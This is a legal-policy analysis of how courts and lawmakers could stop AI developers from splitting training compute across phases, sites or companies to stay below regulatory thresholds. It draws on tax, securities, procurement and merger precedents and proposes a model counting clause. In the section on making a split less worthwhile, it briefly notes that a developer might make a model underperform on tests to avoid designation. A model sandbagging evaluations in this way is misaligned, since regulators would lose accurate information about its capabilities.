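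By contrast, a court that combined two phases of training on the same weights would only be adding the 0.9T and the 0.7T, which both went into the final model, and would not be inventing anything. *Esmark* helps a developer less here, though the developer could still argue that the first phase was meaningful because it produced a useful model.

Courts can also treat steps as separate when there was real uncertainty about whether one would follow another. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* (2010) summarizes a case in which a family company gave a conservation group options to buy three parcels of land at reduced prices. The tax authority argued that the sales were interdependent. The Tax Court disagreed because the group could have bought any parcel without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

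A developer is in a similar position if its second phase depends on money it has not raised or on test results it cannot predict. The uncertainty has to be real, and a review after phase one is weak evidence of that if the company has already promised customers the 1.6T model and would approve the second phase whatever the tests showed. The review is stronger evidence if the company has stopped other projects at the same stage and could sell the 0.9T model as it is.

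Even a carefully arranged series of transactions can survive the step-transaction doctrine. The IRS, the US tax authority, concluded in one piece of advice that it should not apply the doctrine to a series that promoters had marketed to taxpayers, because each step had "independent economic significance". The first phase of a split run would probably meet that test if it produced a model with paying customers.

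A developer could also argue that the end result test should not apply to numerical thresholds. The Tenth Circuit declined to use it for the 80% ownership rule, relying on *Granite Trust Co. v. United States* (1956). In that case, a company sold some of a subsidiary's shares and gave two to charity so that it would escape an earlier version of the rule. The First Circuit held that the rule set specific conditions, which taxpayers could choose to meet or avoid, and that the sales counted because the buyers really owned the shares. If a court saw a compute threshold the same way, the planned open release would stay divided, because it meets only the end result test. The court could still apply the interdependence test, as the Tenth Circuit did in *Associated Wholesale Grocers*.

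A regulator that lost under *Esmark* might instead argue economic substance, the ground on which the Tenth Circuit (2026) decided *Liberty Global*. But that doctrine has its own tests, and a training phase that produces a useful model would often pass them.

### Where the doctrine would change the result

When one developer trains the same weights in two phases, the doctrine changes nothing in the EU or California, because the counting rules already add the phases together. Those rules also cover an unplanned second phase, which the doctrine would leave separate under *Penrod*. A developer therefore can't use *Penrod* as a defense by showing that it changed its mind after phase one, though the same evidence can still affect when its duties began.

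The doctrine also would not change how the EU treats merged weights, because the EU already counts the compute used to produce each component. California's wording is less clear, and the doctrine would strengthen the case there for counting all 1.6T if the developer had trained the four components only to merge them.

The doctrine would be more useful against repeated small steps under a rule that applies to each step separately. For example, if B had planned two 0.2T additions to A's 0.9T model together, a court could combine them into one 0.4T modification, which exceeds the EU's one-third limit. It could also combine a planned series of small updates that a developer had divided to avoid the reporting rule in its own safety framework.

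The doctrine could matter most when one company hands a model over to another, because A and B might each escape responsibility for the 1.19T model. Combining their work gives a total of 1.19T but does not determine which company is responsible. If B returns the weights to A, a court can disregard B's part and hold A responsible, much as the Tenth Circuit disregarded the store manager's company. If B keeps the model and sells it for its own profit, B's part is real and there is no intermediary to disregard. The court would then need a basis in the statute for holding A, B or both responsible for the whole run.

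Successive modifications by independent companies would be even harder to combine. If three companies each improve a published model without any agreement, they have no common plan, and each company's model may be useful without the next. The first company's expectation that others would build on its weights would not be enough, because anyone who publishes weights expects that.

The other case where the doctrine might add something is a teacher model that never reaches the market. Suppose a developer trains a teacher for 0.9T, spends 0.05T generating data with it, and trains a student on that data for 0.35T. The total is 1.3T, but neither model exceeds the threshold. If the developer never uses the teacher for anything else, training it would have been pointless without the student, so the steps seem to meet the interdependence test. If the teacher took 1.2T, it would be a frontier model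 in California anyway, and the doctrine would mainly affect whether the student needed its own transparency report.

The developer has a good reply under *Esmark*. The teacher's training shaped the student through the data, but those 0.9T of operations never updated the student's weights. The thresholds apply to models, and a court can find that the developer ran one 1.3T project without finding that it trained a 1.3T model. To count the teacher's training, the court would have to interpret "trained" to include training another model that writes the data. That is harder to justify in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the teacher's training, than in California, where the statute does not mention distillation.

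The argument for combining the steps also weakens as the teacher gains other uses. If the same 0.9T teacher generates data for five students, its training would still have been worthwhile without any one of them. A court that combined the steps anyway would have to count the 0.9T five times or divide it among the students, and none of the three tests provides a way to divide it.

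## Whether courts could apply these doctrines without a statute

The EU, Californian and New York laws do not mention substance over form or step transactions. To use either doctrine against a split training run, a regulator would have to persuade a court that its reasoning extends beyond tax. American judges sometimes look past legal form in other fields, but they hesitate when a statute sets a fixed number or carries a penalty. The EU has a general principle against abuse of rights that applies without a statute, but it may let the Commission reclassify a model without letting it fine the provider. The main precedents come from fields such as securities, television and road building, so a regulator would have to argue by analogy to apply them to training compute.

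### Looking past form outside tax

In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company sold investors strips of citrus grove, and a sister company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit. On paper, most buyers had bought land and signed a separate service contract. The US Supreme Court gave more weight to economic reality than to form. It read the contracts together and found an "investment contract", a type of security that the seller should have registered.

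*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) involved a technical split. Under US copyright law, a company needs permission to transmit a television program "to the public". Aereo streamed broadcast television to its subscribers, but gave each one a separate antenna and a separate copy of the program. It argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions and no public one. The Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3, because Congress had rewritten the law in 1976 to cover cable companies and Aereo offered much the same service. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that closing loopholes is Congress's job.

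A regulator could cite both cases against a developer that divides one model between several legal entities. But "investment contract" and "to the public" are flexible terms, and neither case involved a numerical limit.

### Emerson Electric and the 10% rule

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reliance Electric Co. v. Emerson Electric Co.* (1972) did involve a numerical threshold. A securities law meant to curb insider trading requires anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's shares to hand over the profit from buying and selling them within six months. The rule applies only if the owner held more than 10% "both at the time of the purchase and ...".

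Emerson bought 13.2% of Dodge Manufacturing in June 1967 at $63 a share, in a failed takeover bid. Emerson's general counsel then outlined a plan to sell in two steps. In August Emerson sold just enough shares, at $68, to bring its holding down to 9.96%. Two weeks later it sold the rest at $69. The trial court found a single plan to avoid the law and treated the two sales as one.

The Supreme Court disagreed 4–3 and let Emerson keep the profit from the second sale. The majority reasoned that Congress had chosen a mechanical rule so that courts would not have to investigate motives, and it refused to search for "the will-o'-the-wisp of an investor's 'intent'". It said Congress could amend the statute if two-step sales were a problem. Justice Douglas, in dissent, called the result "a mutilation of the Act".

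Emerson's sales closely resemble a split run because they followed one plan, and the only reason for the first sale was a fixed numerical threshold. However, the securities rule measured ownership at particular moments, while compute laws measure a total, so the decision does not help a developer that trains one model in two phases. It would help two companies in California that agree to divide the training of one model into parts of 0.9T and 0.7T. If the state relied on their shared plan to combine the two parts, they could answer that the Supreme Court had refused to let a plan decide whether someone is above a numerical limit.

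The U.S. Supreme Court majority also wrote that when a term has more than one possible meaning, judges should choose the one that best serves the statute's purpose. It noted that courts had treated people as company officers if they did an officer's work without the title. This reasoning supports the state's argument that a parent "used" the compute of a subsidiary whose training it directed, and a court would not need to examine motives to accept it.

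### Fair notice and narrow reading

Judges are more cautious when a law carries penalties, because the US Constitution requires that people have fair warning of what the law punishes, and courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

The First Circuit applied both rules to splitting in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), a year before Congress banned it for cash transactions. In late 1980, Theodore Anzalone bought twelve checks from a Boston bank for about $100,000 in total, each below the $10,000 reporting limit. Prosecutors argued that the purchases were one "structured" transaction and that Anzalone had concealed this. The court reversed his conviction. The Treasury could have required customers to report, but had placed the duty on banks alone, and a 1981 government report had warned Congress that the rules did not prohibit splitting. The court wrote that if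 the government wanted customers to disclose such transactions, it should require that "in plain language".

Other courts had taken what the First Circuit, quoting a common label, called the "sensible, substance-over-form approach". One had upheld the conviction of a bank chairman who divided a $45,000 cash transaction into five bundles of $9,000. The First Circuit attributed that result partly to his duty, as chairman, to disclose to the bank what he was doing. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Meyer* recounts a similar ruling against a bank president.

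It therefore matters who has the duty to report. Compute laws place it on the developer, so a developer that splits its own run is closer to the bank's chairman than to Anzalone. Two independent companies that each stay below the threshold are closer to Anzalone, because on a literal reading neither has a duty. Judge Aldrich made a similar distinction in a separate opinion. He thought that hiding an existing duty from the bank was different from "avoiding creating one". Anzalone had bought three of the checks on a single day, and Aldrich believed the bank already had to report those.

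A written rule removes most of this difficulty. After the ban on structuring, some defendants still argued that they lacked fair notice, but courts at first uniformly rejected the argument, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*.

Anzalone faced prison, whereas a developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty, but the fair notice requirement applies to civil penalties too. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency rulings, including about $1.24 million in fines against ABC stations, because the agency had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

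Californian courts apply the rule of narrow reading more flexibly. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the state sued companies whose faucets leached lead, under a law against discharging certain chemicals into a "source of drinking water". The companies argued that the law should be read narrowly because it carried penalties. The California Supreme Court held that a faucet could be such a source, explaining that narrow reading is mainly for criminal statutes and that courts generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public.

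Under that approach, the attorney general could reasonably ask a court to count an empty subsidiary's training as its parent's. The state would find it harder to win a penalty the first time it relied on a surprising interpretation, such as one that combined the compute of two independent companies. In that case, it might do better to seek an injunction under its unfair-competition law requiring the companies to publish reports from then on.

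### Less deference to agencies

Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

This changes little for existing compute thresholds, because no federal statute sets one and *Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts interpret state laws. California's courts never followed *Chevron*. Since *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), they have used their own judgment and given an agency's view more or less weight depending on the circumstances.

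The decision would matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department then announced that "training" a student model includes training its teacher. Under *Chevron*, if the statute was ambiguous, a developer would have had to show that the department's reading was unreasonable. Now the department would have to convince the court that its reading was the best one, which would be difficult if the teacher's operations never updated the student's weights. Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, and *Loper Bright* requires courts to respect that authority within its limits. Explicit power to decide how developers count compute would therefore help the department much more than a vague statute would.

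### The EU principle against abuse of rights

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has long held that nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends, so European judges do not need to borrow from tax law. The court set out a two-part test for abuse in *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). Emsland-Stärke, a German company, exported starch products to Switzerland in 1987 and received export refunds. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany or on to Italy, unaltered and by the same means of transport. The two Swiss buyers shared an address and managers. German customs demanded about DM 320,000 back, although the exports had met every formal condition.

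The court held that a finding of abuse requires an objective element and a subjective one. The result must defeat the purpose of the rules even though the company formally complied with them, and the company must have intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

The CJEU's *Halifax plc v Commissioners of Customs & Excise* (2006) applied the principle to value added tax (VAT), which businesses can usually reclaim on their purchases. Halifax, a bank, could reclaim less than 5% because most of its services were exempt. When it needed four call centres, it lent money to one subsidiary, which paid another to have them built. The first subsidiary then claimed back about £7.1 million. The court accepted that these were real transactions, whatever their purpose, but held that a company cannot deduct VAT on the basis of an abusive practice. It also restated the subjective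 element in a form that is easier to prove, requiring objective factors to show that the essential aim was a tax advantage. The principle does not apply where the activity may have another explanation.

In *Cussens* (2017), the CJEU had to decide whether the principle prohibiting abusive practices applied without national legislation. Three co-owners had built 15 holiday homes in Ireland. Before selling them, they leased them to an associated company for just over 20 years and leased them back for two. They cancelled both leases within a month, which made the later sales free of VAT under Irish law. The court's press release, *The prohibition of abusive practices in the sphere of VAT is applicable* (2017), explains that the principle applies even if no national law provides for it. The principle also covers rights and advantages that come from EU regulations, and the AI Act is one. According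 to *Prohibition of abusive practices as a "general principle" of EU law*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, the court has since confirmed the principle in two further judgments.

The judgment, as reproduced by VATupdate, also held that courts should consider the aim of the leases separately from the sales that followed. This approach would help the Commission challenge a split run. Every training run has a commercial purpose, so a developer could always say that the whole project was meant to produce a product. If a court looked only at the hand-over to a second company, the developer would have to explain why that company did the last 0.29T.

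Staying below 10^25 is less clearly an "advantage". Emsland-Stärke claimed a refund and Halifax a deduction, whereas a developer below the threshold claims nothing. The Irish exemption is the nearest parallel, because it also prevented a liability from arising. An independent company with its own product would have a simpler defense, since it could easily show another explanation for its training. In this respect the European principle is more generous than the American step-transaction doctrine, under which a good business reason does not always stop a court from treating the steps as one.

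### Reclassified but not fined

Suppose company A trains a model for 0.9T and arranges for a friendly company, B, to add 0.29T and release the model in January 2027. Neither notifies the Commission, and A involves B only because of the one-third rule for modifiers. In October the Commission finds out and decides that the hand-over was abusive.

Under *Halifax*, authorities must redefine abusive transactions to restore the situation that would have existed without them. Without the hand-over, A would have trained a 1.19T model, so the Commission could treat A as the model's provider. But the CJEU held that a finding of abuse must not lead to a penalty, which would need "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". Repaying a tax refund is not a penalty, because it only returns money that was never due. Similarly, making A notify the Commission and assess the model's risks would only put A where it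 should have been. Fining A for failing to notify from January to October, however, would punish it for missing a duty that nobody could attribute to it until the Commission redefined the hand-over.

The Commission could answer that the AI Act clearly authorizes fines for failing to notify, and that the court's interpretations apply from the date a law entered into force. That is a good answer if Article 51, which counts the "cumulative amount" of computation, and the Act's definition of a provider already cover A, because the Commission then does not need the abuse principle. If it does need the principle to make A responsible, A has the better argument.

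| Consequence | The Act's own words cover A | Only the abuse principle covers A |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties | Apply from the day the model passed T | Apply after the Commission's decision, and perhaps in theory from the day the model passed T |
| Fine for silence from January to October | Possible, if A was negligent or acted intentionally | Probably fails |
| Fine for ignoring the decision | Possible | Possible |
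| Fine for misleading answers to the Commission | Possible | Possible |

The Commission would therefore be wise to argue ordinary interpretation first and abuse second. Used alone, the abuse principle would be a weak deterrent, because a company that lost would only have to start complying in October with duties it should have met since January, after nine months of sales without them.

### Roads, peat and power lines

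The European cases closest to a split run are about environmental assessment. An EU directive requires authorities to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them. Ireland had exempted certain projects below a set size, including peat extraction and new forestry. The Commission objected that developers could escape assessment by dividing projects into smaller sections, according to edie, an environmental news site. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU held that such thresholds were unlawful if they ignored the cumulative effect of several projects, because splitting projects must not defeat the directive's purpose.

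In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the CJEU considered work that had actually been split. Madrid was rebuilding almost all of its ring road and had divided the work into 15 projects. Regional rules required an environmental assessment for work on more than five kilometres of road, and only one of the projects was that long. The city denied that it intended to avoid the EU directive on these assessments. The court told the Spanish judge to decide whether the projects belonged together by considering how close and how similar they were and how they interacted, and it did not make the city's motive part of the test.

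A year later, the CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009) concerned a power line of about 48 kilometres between Italy and Austria. The directive required an assessment for lines longer than 15 kilometres. Only 7.4 kilometres were in Austria, so the provincial government had decided that no assessment was necessary. The court held that the whole line counted towards the threshold.

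Article 51 has a similar structure. The legislator's concern is significant effects in the environmental directive and high-impact capabilities in the AI Act, and the number in each helps to identify them. Passing 10^25 only raises a presumption that a model has those capabilities. This supports adding up all the training behind one model, even when two companies each did part of it for innocent reasons. Training for 0.9T and then 0.29T on the same weights produces a single model, much as 15 road projects produce a single ring road. The reasoning doesn't extend to two 0.95T versions of one base, which do not share their later training.

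The comparison is also weaker because the compute threshold only creates a presumption. If Madrid had succeeded in splitting its road, the combined effects might never have been assessed, whereas the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. A court therefore has less reason to adopt a broad reading of which compute counts, although designation is slower and requires evidence that the presumption makes unnecessary.

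A larger difference is who bears the duty. In the environmental cases, courts told public authorities to carry out assessments, and nobody faced a fine. These cases can support a total of 1.19T, but they don't show whether A or B must report it. A judgment also doesn't guarantee enforcement. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking Ireland back to court because peat-cutting continues without assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares.

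### The case for and against carrying the doctrines over

The best argument for extending the doctrines is that a compute threshold is meant to measure a physical quantity. If a company can change its total by registering a subsidiary, the law binds only companies that choose not to do so. Developers at this scale know their totals and employ lawyers, so they should not be surprised when a regulator counts all the compute used to train one model together. Judges could reach that result without mentioning tax, as they did for citrus groves in *SEC v. Howey* and television antennas in *ABC v. Aereo*.

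On the other hand, legislators can require companies' figures to be combined when they want to. SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with its affiliates' revenue, but not their compute. Taxpayers can also consult ninety years of decisions since *Gregory*, while AI developers have no comparable body of decisions. Even in tax law, judges still disagree about numerical limits, as *Summa Holdings* showed. California's legislature could also amend the definitions, which the state must already review every year.

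The argument for extending these doctrines is convincing against a company that exists only on paper. It is much weaker against two independent companies, because a court would have to create a rule for joint responsibility that the legislature did not write.

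## Written rules against splitting, and how one for training compute might read

Courts have less need to stretch old doctrines when legislation contains an explicit rule against splitting. EU platform law, American merger law and EU procurement law each have one. These rules differ mainly in whether a regulator must prove the purpose of a split or only its effect. No AI law appears to have a general rule against splitting, but lawmakers could build one from these three and from existing proposals for counting compute.

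### Two rules that depend on purpose

The European Union's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the very large companies behind services such as app stores, search engines and social networks. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds for size and use, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 13(1) forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services to circumvent those thresholds. A company whose service has 60 million users could not avoid the duties by relaunching it as two apps with 30 million each.

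The consequences are milder than the wording suggests. The Commission can designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split, and can demand any information it needs to investigate the split. But the act does not list splitting itself as a breach that can lead to a fine. The Commission can fine the company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to report that it met the thresholds or for giving misleading answers. The 10% maximum applies to a gatekeeper that breaks its duties after designation.

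The American rule concerns mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act with the Justice Department, has had a rule against avoidance, 16 CFR 801.90, since 1978. If companies use a transaction or "other device" to avoid the act, the authorities disregard it and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

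In one example the FTC (2010) gives with the rule, a company sells twenty hardware stores for $60 million when the reporting threshold is $50 million. Buyer and seller sign five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. The FTC treats the contracts as one sale because the split appears intended to avoid the act.

In July 2026, the FTC announced its largest penalty for breaking the notification rules, in a case about a two-step deal. Honigman's *The FTC’s Largest-Ever Penalty for HSR Act Violations* identifies the companies as Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, and the business Edwards acquired as JC Medical. According to National Law Review, the buyer acquired the target and also invested in the target's parent. Neither step reached the reporting threshold, but the FTC alleged that they were parts of one deal that did. The buyer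 agreed to pay $10 million and the seller $2 million. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the FTC could prove their purpose.

The authorities can also challenge how companies divide a total between the parts. In a complaint that quoted the same rule, the Department of Justice objected to Sara Lee's October 1991 purchase of a rival's shoe-care business. Sara Lee had paid $25.8 million under two contracts, $13.1 million for the American assets and $12.7 million for the British ones. The department said the American assets were worth more than $15 million, the threshold at the time. A developer that trains two models at once could do something similar by assigning shared work, such as generating data, to whichever model has more room below the threshold.

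### A rule that depends on effect

Public authorities in the EU must follow common tendering rules for contracts above certain values, currently about €5.4 million for building work. Article 5(3) of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) forbids them from splitting a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, "unless justified by objective reasons". A city that builds a €9 million school under three €3 million contracts must follow the directive for all three, whatever its motive.

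The rest of the article contains details that would be useful in a compute rule. An authority may award small lots of a building project separately if each is below €1 million and together they make up no more than 20% of the total value. For regular purchases, such as cleaning services, it adds up the contracts over twelve months. It also adds up the purchases of its separate units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its purchasing may be counted alone. A compute rule could similarly distinguish a subsidiary that runs its own AI projects from one that only carries out its parent's training plan.

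European courts did not require proof of intention even when the law referred to it. An older directive prohibited splitting building contracts "with the intention of avoiding" its rules. In *Spain v Commission* (2013), the European Commission had cut EU funding for water projects in Andalusia by 10 to 25%, partly because the managers had split contracts. Spain argued that the Commission had to prove an intention to evade. According to Sanchez-Graells's *Avoidance of EU #publicprocurement rules by artificial contract split*, the General Court ruled that it did not matter whether the split resulted from intention, negligence or technical difficulties.

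The court looked instead at whether the contracts produced a single "work", meaning one that served a single economic or technical function. It treated simultaneous tendering, similar notices, a single area and a single buyer as supporting evidence. Spain lost part of a subsidy rather than paying a fine, so the case doesn't show that a regulator could punish a company without proving fault.

The exception for objective reasons is newer than the rule. Sanchez-Graells notes in *No special rules for calculation of value thresholds* that the exception was not in the 2004 directive, and expects it to cause significant litigation.

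The wording may change again, because the European Commission announced a replacement regulation in September 2026 in *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. An earlier Commission draft barred public buyers from designing a purchase "with the intention of excluding it" from the regulation. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which would apply only two years after it enters into force.

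| Rule | Trigger | What the authorities must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13(1) | Purpose | The company divided its services to get around the thresholds | The Commission can designate the company anyway |
| US merger rule, 16 CFR 801.90 | Purpose | The companies chose the structure to avoid notification | The authorities ignore the structure and can seek a penalty for the missing notification |
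| EU procurement directive, Article 5(3) | Effect | The parts belong together, and dividing them kept them outside the rules | The rules apply unless the buyer has objective reasons for the division |

The difference matters most when a company has a plausible explanation. Suppose a parent uses 0.9T of compute to train a model, and its subsidiary uses another 0.7T to train the same model further. Under a purpose test, the regulator needs evidence of why the group used a subsidiary, and the best evidence is in the group's emails. Under an effect test, the regulator shows that all the training went into one model and that neither company exceeded T alone. The group then has to explain why it split the training, which is reasonable because it knows its reasons and the regulator doesn't.

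An effect test also covers companies that never thought about the threshold. That is acceptable if they only have to file a report, but harsh if they also have to pay a fine. A rule for compute should therefore use effect to decide which operations count toward the threshold, and purpose to decide whether to punish a company that counted them differently.

### What the AI laws contain

The AI Act has no rule against dividing a training run. Recital 22 addresses circumvention, but only by companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use inside it. The Commission instead defines a model broadly and counts the compute used to produce any reused weights, so most splits by a single developer need no separate rule.

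California's SB 53 has no such rule either. New York comes closest by defining a person to include a group acting in concert, but it doesn't say how to count the group's compute. The Illinois act appears to deal with corporate structure only by adding affiliates' revenue, and the federal FRONTIER Act only by adding their revenue and spending. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, doesn't appear to go further.

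The corporate-structure clause in California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with liability. It would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if they had set up their structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability and the structure frustrated the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause could have made a parent pay its subsidiary's penalty. It would not have added the subsidiary's 0.7T to the parent's 0.9T, so if neither company had a duty, neither would have owed a penalty.

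A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 approaches the problem mainly through hardware. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and have governments gather advanced chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors who could see what all the chips were doing would rely less on developers' own counts of the compute they used. This would require far more intrusive supervision than any of the laws above, which all leave the counting to developers.

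### Seven principles for counting

The most developed proposal for closing gaps in the count is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier. They recommend that regulators:

1. count all the cost and compute that a developer spends upstream of the final system, including on teacher models and training data;
2. exclude existing resources that are openly available for free;
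3. exclude work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable;
4. accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical;
5. require an itemized report that an auditor can check;
6. use separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties;
7. update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

Their definition of a developer treats several companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so they cannot each claim a separate allowance of T. Two companies that only expect to build on each other's published work still count as separate developers.

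The second principle has an exception for a developer's own recent releases. Otherwise, a developer could train a base model for 0.9T, publish it, and then leave that compute out of its total when training the model further. Casper, Bailey and Schreier suggest counting anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before it began developing the new model. The time limit is a weakness, because a developer that published its base model in January and began developing the next version in September would count only the new 0.7T, although EU and Californian rules already count the full 1.6T. There is no good reason to exclude a developer's own weights from its total because of their age.

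Under the sixth principle, exceeding either a compute threshold or a cost threshold would be enough for a model to be covered. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost of $100 million, so a developer could escape by staying below either one. But developers could also split training to stay under a separate cost threshold. At the chip price and speed in the New York example, with T set at California's threshold, 0.9T costs about $125 million and 0.7T about $97 million. A separate $100 million trigger would therefore cover the company that did the first part of the training but not the company that finished the model.

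### A model clause

A legislature could combine these ideas in four short paragraphs:

> 1. A model's training compute includes every operation used to train its weights, any earlier weights it was made from, and any teacher model, and every operation used to generate its training data. Operations count regardless of when or where they took place, or which company performed them.
>
> 2. The developer of a model is the company that completes it. Companies that agree to develop a model together are one developer, and each is responsible for the developer's duties.
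>
> 3. If a developer divides its work in another way that keeps a model below the threshold, the regulator must count the parts together unless the developer shows objective reasons for the division.
>
> 4. If a duty arises only under paragraph 3, the regulator may not fine the developer for its earlier failure to comply unless the regulator proves that the developer divided the work to avoid the threshold.

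Paragraph 1 has no exception for objective reasons. A shortage of electricity may explain why a developer used two sites, but it doesn't change the total. Reasons matter only under paragraph 3, which is for arrangements the drafters did not foresee. Paragraph 1 also covers less than the first of the seven principles, because it leaves out trial models that the developer deleted and that only people learned from.

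The table applies the clause to the five ways of dividing a 1.6T run.

| Division | EU today | California today | Under the model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases, 0.9T and 0.7T | 1.6T | 1.6T | 1.6T |
| Two sites, 0.8T each | 1.6T | 1.6T | 1.6T |
| Two companies, 0.9T and 0.7T | 1.6T | Disputed | 1.6T; both are responsible if they agreed to develop the model together, otherwise the second company |
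| Four models of 0.4T each, merged | 1.6T | Disputed | 1.6T |
| Teacher 1.2T, generated data 0.05T, student 0.35T | 0.4T for the student | 0.35T or 0.4T for the student | 1.6T for the student |

In the EU, the clause changes the total only for distillation. It also settles who must report when a second company adds 0.29T to a 0.9T model. That company completed the model, so it is responsible for all 1.19T, and the one-third rule no longer exempts it from reporting. The clause would help more in California, where it would also resolve the disputes over hand-overs and merging.

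A rule against avoidance adds little once a law counts the right operations and names a responsible company, as paragraphs 1 and 2 do. A legislature that dislikes open-ended powers could therefore drop paragraphs 3 and 4 and still cover all five plans.

### Honest reuse and a safe harbour

As drafted, the clause would also cover many companies that nobody needs to regulate. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a published 1.6T model to summarize patient notes, using 0.001T of compute. The hospital has completed a new model, so it would be the developer of a 1.601T model and owe the full set of duties. The clause would also apply to the small phone assistant distilled from a 1.2T teacher.

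Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose excluding open resources altogether, which would protect the hospital. They argue that records of how open models and data were made are often inconsistent, and that everyone can already start from these resources without effort. But a full exclusion would again let companies split training between them. Company B could download A's free 0.9T model, train it for another 0.7T, and report only 0.7T. The exclusion would also not help the phone assistant, whose teacher is not open.

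A narrower safe harbour, meaning a defined situation in which a company can be sure that it has no duty, would work better:

> 5. If a developer started from random weights or from weights that an unrelated company had published, and its own operations on the model, including generating data for it, total less than 0.1T, only those operations count.

This protects the hospital and the maker of the phone assistant. It doesn't protect B, which added 0.7T, or a developer that makes a small update to its own 1.6T model. It also doesn't protect a company that merges several small models, because a merged model starts from neither random weights nor a single published set.

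Independent companies could still build a large model in small steps. Starting from a published 0.9T model, it would take eight companies, each adding just under 0.1T in turn, to pass 1.6T. Under the Commission's one-third rule, three would be enough. Eight companies that each improve and publish the same model, with no agreement between them, seem unlikely to be carrying out a plan.

The right figure for the safe harbour depends on the law's threshold. In the EU, 0.1T is 10^24 operations. In California it is 10^25, equal to the whole EU threshold, so the state might prefer a smaller share. A company that adds more compute than the safe harbour allows would need to know how much went into the model it started from. The law could let it rely on the original developer's published figure, or on a reasonable estimate if there is none.

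### Advance rulings

No safe harbour can cover every unclear case. For example, the two 0.95T versions of one 0.8T base are separate models under paragraph 1, but paragraph 3 might combine them. The developer could answer that programmers and scientists need different products, which sounds like an objective reason. Casper, Bailey and Schreier acknowledge the difficulty with closely related models and suggest that policymakers might regulate "model families" or developers instead, but they leave the details to others.

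An advance ruling would let the developer find out whether the versions count separately before it spends the money to train them. The developer would describe the planned training, and the regulator would answer within a fixed time. The itemized report in the fifth principle could serve as the application form. If the developer then trained the versions as described, the regulator could not fine it for relying on the answer.

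The answer is of little use unless it binds the regulator. FTC staff have long given informal advice on the merger rules. In 2003 they said that companies never needed to treat special dividends as a device for avoidance, but they later withdrew that interpretation, explaining that such dividends could be avoidance devices. A regulator should be free to change its mind about future training runs, but not about one that a developer has already begun in reliance on a ruling.

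Advance rulings also have drawbacks. The regulator needs staff who understand training plans, and the plans are trade secrets that could leak. A company might submit several versions of a plan to find the largest one that escapes the duties. Publishing the rulings without company names would reduce the advantage of doing this, since every developer would learn which plans escape the duties.

### Making a split less worthwhile

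A law can also reduce what a developer gains from staying below a compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the models the threshold is meant to cover. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

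Designation is useful against the splits whose compute is hardest to count. If a 0.4T student model performs like a frontier model and 15,000 businesses use it, the Commission does not have to decide whether the teacher's training belongs in the total or prove why the developer split the training, because it classifies the model by what it can do and how widely people use it.

However, the systemic-risk duties apply only after the Commission's decision, so a developer that expects designation to take a year might still consider the split worthwhile. It could also try to avoid designation by making the model underperform on tests. Designation is therefore a good backup to a sound compute count but a poor replacement for one. California's SB 53 has no comparable backup if the count is wrong.

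A law could also attach duties to the company instead of the model. For example, it could require every company that spends more than $1 billion on AI development over three years to publish a safety framework. Dividing one run into phases, sites or component models would not help a company avoid this duty, because its total spending would stay the same. Dividing the run between subsidiaries would not help either if the law counted affiliates' spending together.

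The existing American laws take revenue into account only if a company has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue that kept every model below the threshold would have none of the duties.

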